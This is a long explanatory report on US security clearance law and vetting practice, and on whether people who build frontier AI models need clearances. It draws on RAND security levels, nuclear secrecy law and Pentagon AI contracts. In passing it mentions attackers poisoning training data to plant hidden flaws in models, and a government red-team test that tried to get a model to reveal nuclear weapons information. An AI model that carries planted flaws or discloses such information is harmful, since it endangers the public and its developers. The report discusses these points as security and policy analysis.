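# Security clearances for people who build frontier AI, compared with defence practice

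## What a clearance is, and what AI companies have to protect

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, which officials have formally marked as secret because its release would damage national security. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers depend on the system, and more than four million people in the United States hold a clearance. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, mostly work outside it. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are private firms that employ many foreign nationals, and little of the information they work from is classified. Security specialists, including some on those companies' own staff, have begun to ask whether the people who train frontier models need the kind of vetting missile engineers go through. The answer depends a good deal on what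 a clearance does, which is narrower than everyday use of the word suggests.

### Eligibility, access and need to know

The basic American text on clearances is a presidential order, *Executive Order 12968* (1995). It sets three conditions for giving a person access to classified information. An agency must have investigated the person's background, weighed the findings (a stage called adjudication) and found the person eligible. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. And someone who lawfully holds the information must determine that the person needs that specific information for a government function, which is what "need to know" means.

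A clearance meets only the first condition. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine sonar has no right to read a Top Secret file on satellites. Whoever holds that file must check the engineer's eligibility and reason for asking, and must challenge a request that looks unjustified.

The order also limits who may have a clearance. Except at agencies where every employee must hold one, officials may request eligibility only for a person with a demonstrated, foreseeable need for classified access, and not just to let someone move more easily around a guarded building. Applicants also need a sponsor, which must be a government agency or a cleared contractor acting for one. An employer therefore cannot get clearances for its staff simply as proof of good character, which matters a great deal for AI companies.

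People sometimes get access before the finding that should justify it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* recounts a report by the news channel MS Now that one of President Trump's closest aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process. In January 2025 Trump had authorised interim access of up to six months for incoming officials while they were being investigated. The aide may have had this interim access, but reportedly declined several times to submit the forms and received a clearance only later.

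Suitability is a different judgement, about whether someone is fit to hold a federal job at all, and the 1995 order keeps the two apart. The Director of National Intelligence makes vetting policy for national security posts and the director of the Office of Personnel Management makes it for the rest, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting. The two judgements overlap, though, because the clearance process also decides who may hold a "sensitive position", a category of government post, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). So the government sometimes vets people for trustworthiness apart from any access to classified files, but it does so for its own posts.

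A company's background check is a private decision with no standing in the government's system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force that includes AI companies' security engineers, sets out five tiers of staff vetting. It calls the top tier a "clearance", which can mislead, because the company would grant it without opening a government file. The draft presents these tiers as the closest a private firm can come to government vetting, and leaves open whether that is close enough. One gap is legal access to personal records. People with classified access must consent in writing to let government investigators see their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records in certain circumstances, such as unexplained wealth, while they have access and for three years afterwards. That consent applies to authorised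 investigative agencies, which do not include private employers.

### The levels, and how many people hold them

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classified information by the harm an official could reasonably expect from its release. Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when there is significant doubt. A clearance at one level also covers the levels below it.

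Access to compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, requires another approval besides the clearance, under rules set by the head of US intelligence. The Energy Department grants its own clearances, called L and Q, for nuclear information. Federal standards require the same level of investigation for L as for Confidential and Secret, and the same level for Q as for Top Secret and compartmented information.

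Clearance holders are hard to count. The last government-wide report, for 2019, gave 4.2 million eligible people, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret, according to *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. A later ClearanceJobs article estimates that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026, with only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them in jobs that currently use the clearance.

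The two figures measure different things, so the higher newer one does not show that the number of clearances has grown. It comes from a series that covers only the Pentagon (which the government renamed the Department of War in 2025). The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) explains that the series leaves out four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and counts people who have left their posts until their eligibility ends. The underlying records are also poor. When GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, it found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. The evidence does not support a figure much more exact than "more than four million".

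### What a spy would want from an AI company

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model or adapt it with further training, without repeating the research. The weights of an unreleased model may be worth more than those of one already on sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI systems take over AI research, developers will get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access to it.

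Source code is another target, since a company's training software can run to tens of thousands of lines. The task force also lists two less obvious targets, the data going into a model and the model's outputs. An attacker who can tamper with the data can plant hidden flaws in the model, and an attacker who collects enough outputs can train an imitation on them.

AI companies also have know-how to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new model architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer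 its further training. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

This know-how has large, measurable value. Across language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief only one model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang could do little with such a method except sell it, while a state with its own AI industry could use it at once. Training methods therefore appeal most to states, the attackers that the clearance system exists to keep out.

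### Why weights can stay in one place and insights cannot

How much protection an asset needs depends on who is after it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, now used by most of the field, each matched to a grade of attacker. Security Level 1 can likely stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000. Level 2 is meant for a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 is meant for a criminal group of about ten experts with $1 million, and also for insiders, meaning people who misuse access the company gave them. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking and intelligence services, with about 100 people working for a year on $10 million. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people working for years on up to $1 billion.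 The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others, since an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, while systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" theirs.

Weights suit this kind of defence because they exist as files in known locations. Even at Level 2, the 2024 benchmark allows them only on servers, not on laptops. But a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected them to move into data centres.

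At the far end of the scale, Thiergart and colleagues would confine weights to isolated enclaves and physically limit how fast data can leave. The limit works because the weights file is big. If the file is one terabyte and the line out of the enclave carries one megabit per second, a thief who controlled every computer inside would still need about three months to send it out.

Someone could send a page of notes over the same line in a fraction of a second, or take it out without using the line. Insights are found in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's memories, often in several at once, and many engineers need them to do their jobs. Some are short enough to say aloud, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the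 design behind modern language models, which their experts thought could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can also infer some insights from how a released product behaves, which staff vetting cannot prevent.

The RAND team consulted twenty specialists in AI and security, around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and had experts rate how feasible various methods of theft would be for each grade of attacker. The final catalogue has 44 methods. Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category, which covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, and drawing details out of an employee who does not realise what is happening. They judged some routes, including former employees, feasible even for the weakest attackers. Specialists from traditional cybersecurity and from the intelligence world disagreed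 about expensive physical measures such as shielded rooms, but the group overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks. These are twenty people's opinions about what could happen, and they do not show how often such thefts occur. Still, the reasoning is hard to fault, because software that can flag an employee copying a huge file cannot detect one who reveals too much in conversation.

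RAND's main remedy is need to know, a long-standing government practice. At Level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, Level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically, and Level 5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The Level 5 rule is hard on AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across areas.

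The scheme calls for screening new staff at Level 3, and for strict travel rules and reports on personal relationships at Level 4. Only the Level 5 benchmark restricts certain insights to cleared personnel, and even there it allows "an equivalent verification process" in place of a clearance. Clearances are meant to catch planted employees, because compartments limit what those employees can access but don't identify them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call cleared staff an imperfect defence even against this threat.

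### Government secrets and private property

That benchmark is hard to act on because clearances protect government secrets, and most frontier models are private property. Under the 2009 order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. Weights that a company trains with its own money on commercial servers will not normally qualify. The 1995 order allows a clearance only for someone who needs access to classified information, so a company could not get clearances for its staff purely to protect such weights. Staff who do classified government work for an AI company do need clearances, as any contractor's staff would.

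As of December 2026, no US law requires people to hold a security clearance to build a frontier model. The nearest federal measure is President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to give the government early access to certain models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the order shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". "Preclearance" here means approval of a model before release, not security clearance for the people who made it.

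The order does touch on secrecy in two places. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, so a company employee who wanted to see those tests would need a clearance, because the tests are government secrets. It also attaches insider-risk and confidentiality requirements to federal testing of the models, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. Those requirements apply to the government's own access and don't restrict whom a company may hire to train a model.

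## When AI work already requires a clearance

Whether people need a clearance depends on the information they handle, not on their employer or job title. An engineer at an AI company needs one only if part of the job involves classified information, and the law limits what officials can classify.

### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows information to be classified only if four conditions are met. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects, which include military plans, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must expect its release to damage national security and be able to describe how.

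Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. An official with the authority to classify information could not classify the model, because the government does not own it. The company paid for the computing power, wrote the training code and hired the staff, and no agency commissioned the result. This holds even though technology relating to national security is a category that can be classified, and the damage if a hostile state got a copy is easy to describe. A government licence to use the finished model does not change who owns it, just as an agency that buys word-processing software does not come to own its source code.

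Training methods normally fail to qualify for classification for the same reason. Some would also be excluded because the order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, but it must meet the same four conditions. A company that pieces together a better training recipe from published papers has a trade secret, which the order does not cover.

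"Control" is the easiest word to interpret too broadly. An earlier version of the order, Executive Order 12958, defined it as the power of the agency that originated the information, or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models for about two and a half weeks. That looks like control in the everyday sense, but the definition does not cover a regulator's power over someone else's product.

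### Nuclear weapons data

Nuclear weapons are the big exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies whoever owns the data. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because it counts as classified from the moment someone thinks of it until the Energy Department releases it.

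The department's rules are less sweeping than the phrase suggests. *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, a section of the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), lets the department classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, while mathematics, theoretical physics and engineering are presumed open. Officials must also weigh whether the information is already widely known, and must leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about classifying it.

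The department seldom uses this power on private work. In 2001 it classified a privately developed process for enriching uranium, which the newsletter Secrecy News (2001) reported was the first such use in more than twenty years. The newsletter also noted that critics had called the power unconstitutional.

The best-known court test came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could already find Morland's facts in public sources. The government replied that some were not public, and that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement, saying the article's design concepts were not in the public literature.

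In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government. Warren found concepts in the article that did not appear in public sources, and gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and guess correctly. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb also takes a large industrial base, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. The deciding reason was that a mistaken ban on publication could be corrected later, while a thermonuclear war could not.

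The appeal was never decided, because other publications printed the secret and the government dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The case therefore gives some support, but not much, to the idea that the law covers privately assembled nuclear knowledge. One trial judge accepted that idea at a preliminary stage, based on written statements. The case also concerned what a magazine could publish, and nobody asked the court whether Morland needed a clearance to keep knowing what was in the article.

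### Where AI staff meet classified information

Outside nuclear weapons, AI staff need clearances when their work requires access to classified government information, most often because their company sells the government a model. In May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. In the headline of Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), "clears" refers to approving the firms' products for those networks, which is separate from granting their employees security clearances.

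Whoever installs and maintains a model on a classified network still needs a clearance. OpenAI has been the most explicit about this. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promises cleared "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the customer, and cleared safety and alignment researchers. OpenAI runs its own safeguards on the system and wants to check for itself that the Pentagon keeps to agreed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would be hard if none of its safety staff were allowed to see how the model was being used.

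According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US government networks. Anthropic's *Complaint*, filed in March 2026 in a lawsuit against the government, described Claude as the only frontier model then on the Pentagon's classified systems. In a court filing quoted on longform.social, Anthropic said that the government had consistently given its personnel the clearances they needed for classified work, and that those clearances remained in place.

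By then the two sides had fallen out over Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on certain military uses, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court struck down one version of that label in August, but a Washington appeals court upheld another at the end of September, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling. So the government was treating the company as a risk while still trusting individual employees with secrets. It is unclear how long those clearances can last, because officials may request eligibility only for someone with a foreseeable need for access.

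None of these documents gives the number of cleared staff. For the other companies on the Pentagon's list, the agreements are the main evidence that some staff must hold clearances. That evidence is indirect, because a developer can rely on a partner's cleared staff. Anthropic, for example, brought Claude to US intelligence agencies in 2024 through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

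A company may also need cleared staff to read a report on the government's tests of its product. Officials can classify the questions and results of those tests, even though they could never classify the model.

The nuclear tests show how AI work can require a clearance, and also how to avoid that requirement. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal, tried to get Claude to reveal dangerous information. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, and it did not publish the findings. After a year of testing, the agency gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed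 it to be shared with the company's team.

Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. They tested it on hundreds of invented prompts modelled on examples from the agency, and the agency checked the scores. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test was small and used artificial data, and in real use the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. The approach is still promising, because government experts handled the secrets and the company received only what its engineers needed.

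It is less clear whether the new tests of hacking ability will work that way. The White House order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may volunteer such models for up to 30 days of government access before releasing them to other trusted partners, and agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company could therefore submit a model, learn that it had crossed the threshold, and still not know what the threshold was unless some of its staff held clearances.

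In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant De Mooy (2026) argues that this secrecy goes further than it has to. For decades the government published export-control thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, but kept its assessment methods classified. If officials did the same here, a developer could predict whether it faced a review without needing clearances for its staff. Semafor reported in August that the White House had discussed its framework for these reviews with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details.

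Much government testing doesn't require company staff to hold clearances. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The companies provide models, sometimes with reduced safeguards, and government staff test them.

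Threat intelligence is the remaining reason AI work can require a clearance, and the least publicly documented. An agency that learns of a plot to steal a company's weights may hold that warning in classified form, which normally only a cleared employee can receive. Under the 2009 order, the agency can instead put the secret part in a separate annex or write an unclassified version. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or defense of the homeland, the head of an agency can also disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, as long as the agency tells as few people as little as possible.

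### Five people

An engineer who trains new general-purpose models and does no government work needs no clearance, even at a company with a large Pentagon contract. A copy of the model may process secrets on a classified network, but the version on the company's own servers remains private property. The engineer would need a clearance to train a special version on classified data, because that data, and probably anything that would reveal it, belongs to the government.

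A tester needs no clearance to ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon, but may need one to judge the answer. An uncleared tester can compare the answer with textbooks but cannot tell whether a detail missing from all of them is correct, whereas a cleared government scientist can. Anthropic and the nuclear agency therefore divided the work, with agency staff assessing the model's nuclear knowledge and company staff building the filter.

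An engineer who installs a model on a classified network needs a clearance at the level of that network, and will usually get it through an employer that has a facility clearance, the separate approval that lets a company do classified work. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared engineer sent to fix a slow server is still not allowed to read the intelligence reports stored on it. A colleague who prepares the software at the company's offices for someone else to install may never see anything classified, and in that case does not need a clearance.

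A security analyst needs a clearance to receive a classified briefing, but not an unclassified warning. The harder problem is acting on the briefing, because the engineers who could fix the vulnerability may have no clearance, and the analyst cannot tell them what the briefing contained. One cleared person is of limited use if that person can only tell colleagues to change a setting and not explain why. A company that expects classified warnings will want a few cleared people among the engineers and managers who have to act on them, or will have to press the agency for a version it can share internally.

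The remaining case is a researcher whose model writes out a weapon design that nobody supplied. Chemical and biological weapons are on the 2009 order's list of subjects, but the ownership condition still applies, so officials cannot classify the output of a private model on a private computer, however dangerous it is.

A nuclear design falls under the other regime. According to the eCFR's *What is the purpose of this part?*, the Energy Department's rules cover any person who generates information that could be Restricted Data. "Person" includes a company, so it hardly matters that a machine did the writing. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's classification director rules on it. Read literally, the rules mean the researcher would hold classified information as soon as the answer appeared on the screen, with no clearance and no approved computer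 to keep it on. But under the same rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information, and it is not obvious how the presumption can bind a private person before either of them has acted.

Morland's article is the closest precedent, since Morland also worked out a design without access to secret files. Part of Judge Warren's reasoning applies poorly, because it rested on Morland's skill in choosing among public facts, and here the model chooses them. Warren also feared that a country might skip years of dead ends, and that danger would be just as great if the model's design were right. The design may well be wrong, but the researcher is in no position to know, so the sensible course is to stop circulating the output and contact the department, whose staff can judge it.

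The Energy Department's rules define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A model that reliably produced a genuine nuclear bomb design on request would seem to fit that definition, and everyone with access to its weights might then need a clearance from the department. The department seems not to have taken this view so far, since Anthropic kept selling Claude throughout the nuclear tests. But this is the only way existing law might apply directly to a private company's weights, and it would depend on what the model could do.

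### What would change the answer

A government takeover would do the most to extend clearance requirements to AI work. If the government bought a company's weights or ran the project itself, that would meet the ownership condition for classification, and officials could classify the weights and the methods used to make them. Someone with the authority to classify would still have to decide to do so and describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Staff would then need clearances to keep working on the project, and an emergency exception meant for sharing a little information with a few people could not cover a whole research team.

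Lesser forms of compulsion are harder to judge. Anthropic said in its court filing that the Pentagon had suggested commandeering Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. A company ordered to keep supplying an existing model would probably still own it, but a model built because of an order under the Act looks much more like information produced for the government.

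AI work done with government money may also be subject to classification. In July 2025 four AI companies, including Anthropic, signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Whatever a company makes under such a contract may count as produced for the government, but the models it makes for everyone else do not gain that status because of the contract. Under the 2009 order, contractors and grant holders who create something they believe should be secret must protect it and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A university group's work under a basic research grant would usually stay unclassified, since officials may classify such work only if it clearly relates to national security.

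Congress could also pass a law making certain model weights or training methods secret no matter who produced them, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear weapons information. A president could not easily get the same result by removing the ownership condition from the 2009 order. As De Mooy points out about the June order, an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. A company that had signed no agreement with the government would have good grounds to ignore the amended order.

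Such a law would also have to survive a court challenge. Warren stressed that the government had a specific statute supporting it, but he still treated a ban on publication as a drastic step that only the prospect of thermonuclear war could justify. AI researchers publish constantly, and to block a paper the government would have to persuade a judge that a better way of training a model is comparably dangerous to a working description of a hydrogen bomb.

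## How a person is cleared for defence work

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95 per cent of US federal background investigations, according to GAO. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) puts the agency's share of clearance decisions at 85 per cent. Several intelligence agencies investigate their own people. Since 2018 the government has been rebuilding the clearance process under a programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, so anyone applying in 2026 goes through a mix of old and new procedures.

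Suppose an AI company has a contract to run a model on a Top Secret network and wants one of its machine-learning researchers to look after the model. The researcher was born in India, where their parents and a brother still live, and is now a US citizen, which is normally required for any clearance. The researcher smoked cannabis at weekends until about a year ago, and holds unvested shares, worth several million dollars on paper, which the company will hand over only if the researcher stays. These circumstances are not unusual in the AI industry, and the clearance investigation will cover all of them.

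### Sponsor, post and questionnaire

The company starts the process through its facility security officer, the employee who handles its dealings with the clearance system. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, quotes a federal rule that requires contractors to keep requests to the minimum they need and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore can't clear fifty engineers now in the hope of winning classified work next year.

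The job determines how deeply investigators look into a person's background. For government posts, officials enter the duties into a Position Designation Tool, which rates how much harm someone in the post could do. For a contractor's employee, the depth depends on the level of classified access specified in the contract. Until recently there were five tiers, with Secret clearances at Tier 3 and Top Secret at Tier 5. The new scheme has three: Low for jobs with little risk, Moderate for Confidential and Secret clearances, and High for Top Secret and compartmented information. The Moderate and High tiers also cover "public trust" posts, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, so clearances and public trust posts in the same tier now use the same kind of investigation.

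The FBI became the first agency to investigate under the new standards in April 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which expects every investigating agency to have switched by the end of September 2027. DCSA will handle the researcher's case and could still run it as an old Tier 5 investigation.

The researcher then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86). It asks for about ten years of addresses and jobs, and for foreign travel, close foreign contacts, drug use and money troubles, mostly over the past seven years. A deliberate lie on it is a federal crime. A simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is meant to replace the SF-86 and two other forms by September 2027. Agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, and DCSA is trying them first on people who already hold clearances and are due for a five-yearly update. Investigators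 send back about 3 per cent of submissions for faults such as missing fingerprints, and correcting one takes 12.5 days on average.

A completed SF-86 is also useful to a foreign spy, since it lists a person's debts, relatives and past indiscretions. Two breaches of government systems in 2015 compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf. The Pentagon began building a replacement system in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running. It now expects to finish development in 2027, and the delays have helped push completion of the wider reform from 2026 to 2028.

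### The investigation

Investigators first check the form against records. They look at employment, finances, travel, foreign contacts, criminal history and drug use, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, as a former CIA and National Security Agency official explains in Homeland Security Newswire. A Top Secret case normally includes a long interview with the applicant. Much of the researcher's early life was in India, where American investigators have fewer records to search and fewer neighbours to interview, and that alone can slow a case.

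DCSA has begun using software for some of the routine work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then passing the result to a human. The "months to hours" in the headline can't describe a whole case, since the average Top Secret investigation took 82 days that quarter. Faster record checks would still help by freeing investigators for the interviews.

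### Thirteen guidelines and one judgement

An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the findings add up to an acceptable risk. Every agency uses the same rules, Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. The rules consist of thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement and substance misuse, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each guideline explains why the subject matters, then lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can resolve it.

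Under the directive, adjudicators weigh the whole person, good and bad, over a long enough stretch of life to judge reliability, rather than adding up points. For any troubling conduct, they consider nine things: its seriousness, its circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age and maturity at the time, whether they took part willingly, whether they have changed, their motive, whether the conduct exposes them to pressure, and how likely it is to happen again. A serious fault ten years ago may matter less than a minor one last month. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

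The head of the Pentagon's office of hearings and appeals told a meeting in March that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee on which officials and contractors discuss industrial security. The figure slightly overstates a new applicant's chances, because it includes people the government had already cleared once and leaves out those who looked at the form and never applied. Officials who intend to refuse clearance to a contractor's employee must first give their reasons in writing. Over the past calendar year, the hearings office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong, before any appeal.

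Software called eVetting approves some Secret cases that raise no issues, or only minor ones, under rules that senior officials have agreed. By mid-2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies had adopted it. It would not help the researcher, who needs Top Secret clearance and whose file raises at least three issues.

### Family abroad, cannabis and equity

Foreign influence (Guideline B) is likely to be the hardest of the three. The directive covers leverage as well as loyalty, since a foreign government can put pressure on a loyal citizen by threatening a parent. An adjudicator would ask what the relatives do, whether any of them works for the state, the armed forces or an intelligence service, how often the researcher is in touch with them, and whether the researcher owns property or supports anyone in their country. The country itself matters a great deal, particularly whether it is known to target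 Americans for sensitive information. The same parents would raise many more questions if they lived in China than if they lived in Canada.

The directive allows an adjudicator to set the concern aside if the researcher's ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that the researcher would clearly resolve any conflict in America's favour. A spouse, children, a house and fifteen years in California would help. Someone who naturalised last year and phones family abroad every evening has a weaker case, even though they have done nothing wrong.

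Reporting foreign contacts poses a problem for AI researchers that a shipyard welder doesn't face. The form asks about foreign nationals to whom the applicant has close ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation. For an AI researcher, these may include housemates, former supervisors and the co-authors of most of their papers. Close friends count and ordinary colleagues usually don't, but the researcher has to decide who is close enough to list, knowing that an omission can look like concealment.

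Cannabis use (Guideline H) is easier to deal with. Weekend use counts as illegal drug use because federal law still controls the drug, even though California permits it. The directive sets no fixed period of abstinence. Adjudicators consider whether the use was so long ago, so infrequent or in such circumstances that it is unlikely to recur, and a signed statement of intent to stay away from drugs counts in the applicant's favour. Guidance from the Director of National Intelligence in December 2021 added that past recreational use is relevant but not decisive, and advised people to stop by the time they sign the form. A year without cannabis is a reasonable start. Stopping only the week before signing would look worse, and a plan to resume afterwards would probably lead to a denial, since a federal statute bars agencies from clearing a current unlawful user.

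Lying about past cannabis use would damage an application more than the use itself. A deliberate omission falls under personal conduct (Guideline E), and an adjudicator can't easily attribute it to youth or local custom, because the applicant made it on the clearance form.

The shares fall under financial considerations (Guideline F), which mainly concerns debt, because someone who can't pay the bills may be tempted to sell secrets. The guideline also covers wealth that a person's known income can't explain. Equity from a well-known employer is easy to document with grant letters and tax forms, so a large holding doesn't count against the researcher. Tax is more likely to cause trouble. Someone who exercises options in a private company can owe tax on shares they can't yet sell, and an unpaid tax bill is among the facts the guideline lists. Borrowing heavily against the shares could cause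 the same problem if their value fell.

Guideline K, on handling protected information, can also matter for AI researchers. It covers proprietary information as well as government secrets, so a researcher who took training code when leaving a previous employer would have a problem.

### Working before the decision

A researcher employed by a contractor can receive temporary eligibility, usually called an interim clearance, while the investigation continues. According to Jones, DCSA can grant it only if no adverse information calls the person's eligibility into question. It lasts at most a year unless DCSA extends it, and the holder cannot appeal if DCSA withdraws it. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to Top Secret files, but not to nuclear weapons data, NATO information or cryptographic material unless the holder already has a final Secret clearance. Agencies that control compartmented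 information decide for themselves whether to accept it.

The researcher can't count on an interim clearance because the form lists recent drug use and close family abroad. There is also no published figure for how long an interim clearance takes. The government does publish times for a "preliminary determination", which lets a new hire start a job before vetting finishes but is separate from permission to read classified files. In the spring of 2026 these times were 24 days for the High tier and 11 for the Moderate, though only about half of agencies supplied figures in the most recent round the council describes.

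An AI company can wait for a clearance more easily than many defence contractors can. A new hire at a firm that does only classified work may have nothing to do until the clearance arrives, whereas an AI researcher can go on training commercial models, though the classified project is still delayed. If the project can't wait, the company's best option is to hire someone who already holds a clearance. Within the Pentagon, DCSA takes about two days to accept a cleared person's move to a new organisation at the same level or a lower one.

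### Polygraphs and indoctrination

Most people with a Secret or Top Secret clearance never take a polygraph. The test, whose accuracy is disputed, is used mainly in intelligence work. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) and the FBI give it to applicants, and some especially sensitive Pentagon and Energy Department programmes also use it. The researcher would probably have to take one for a CIA contract but not for an ordinary Pentagon contract. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) lists queues for the test among the reasons some cases take far longer than average.

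Even after a favourable decision, the researcher cannot see classified files until they have signed the nondisclosure agreement, attended a security briefing and shown a need to know. Access to compartmented information also requires indoctrination, or being "read in". The government customer nominates the person, the responsible agency approves, and an authorised officer explains the programme and its rules and obtains a second signature.

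Contractors have complained for more than a year that the armed services won't let more company security staff carry out this step, the last and simplest, so people who have passed every check are left waiting for a briefing. In March a Pentagon official told the NISPPAC meeting that an Air Force pilot scheme had cut the time by 60 to 80 per cent and, by the Pentagon's own estimate, recovered about $100 million a year in working time that contractors could not otherwise bill.

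### After the clearance arrives

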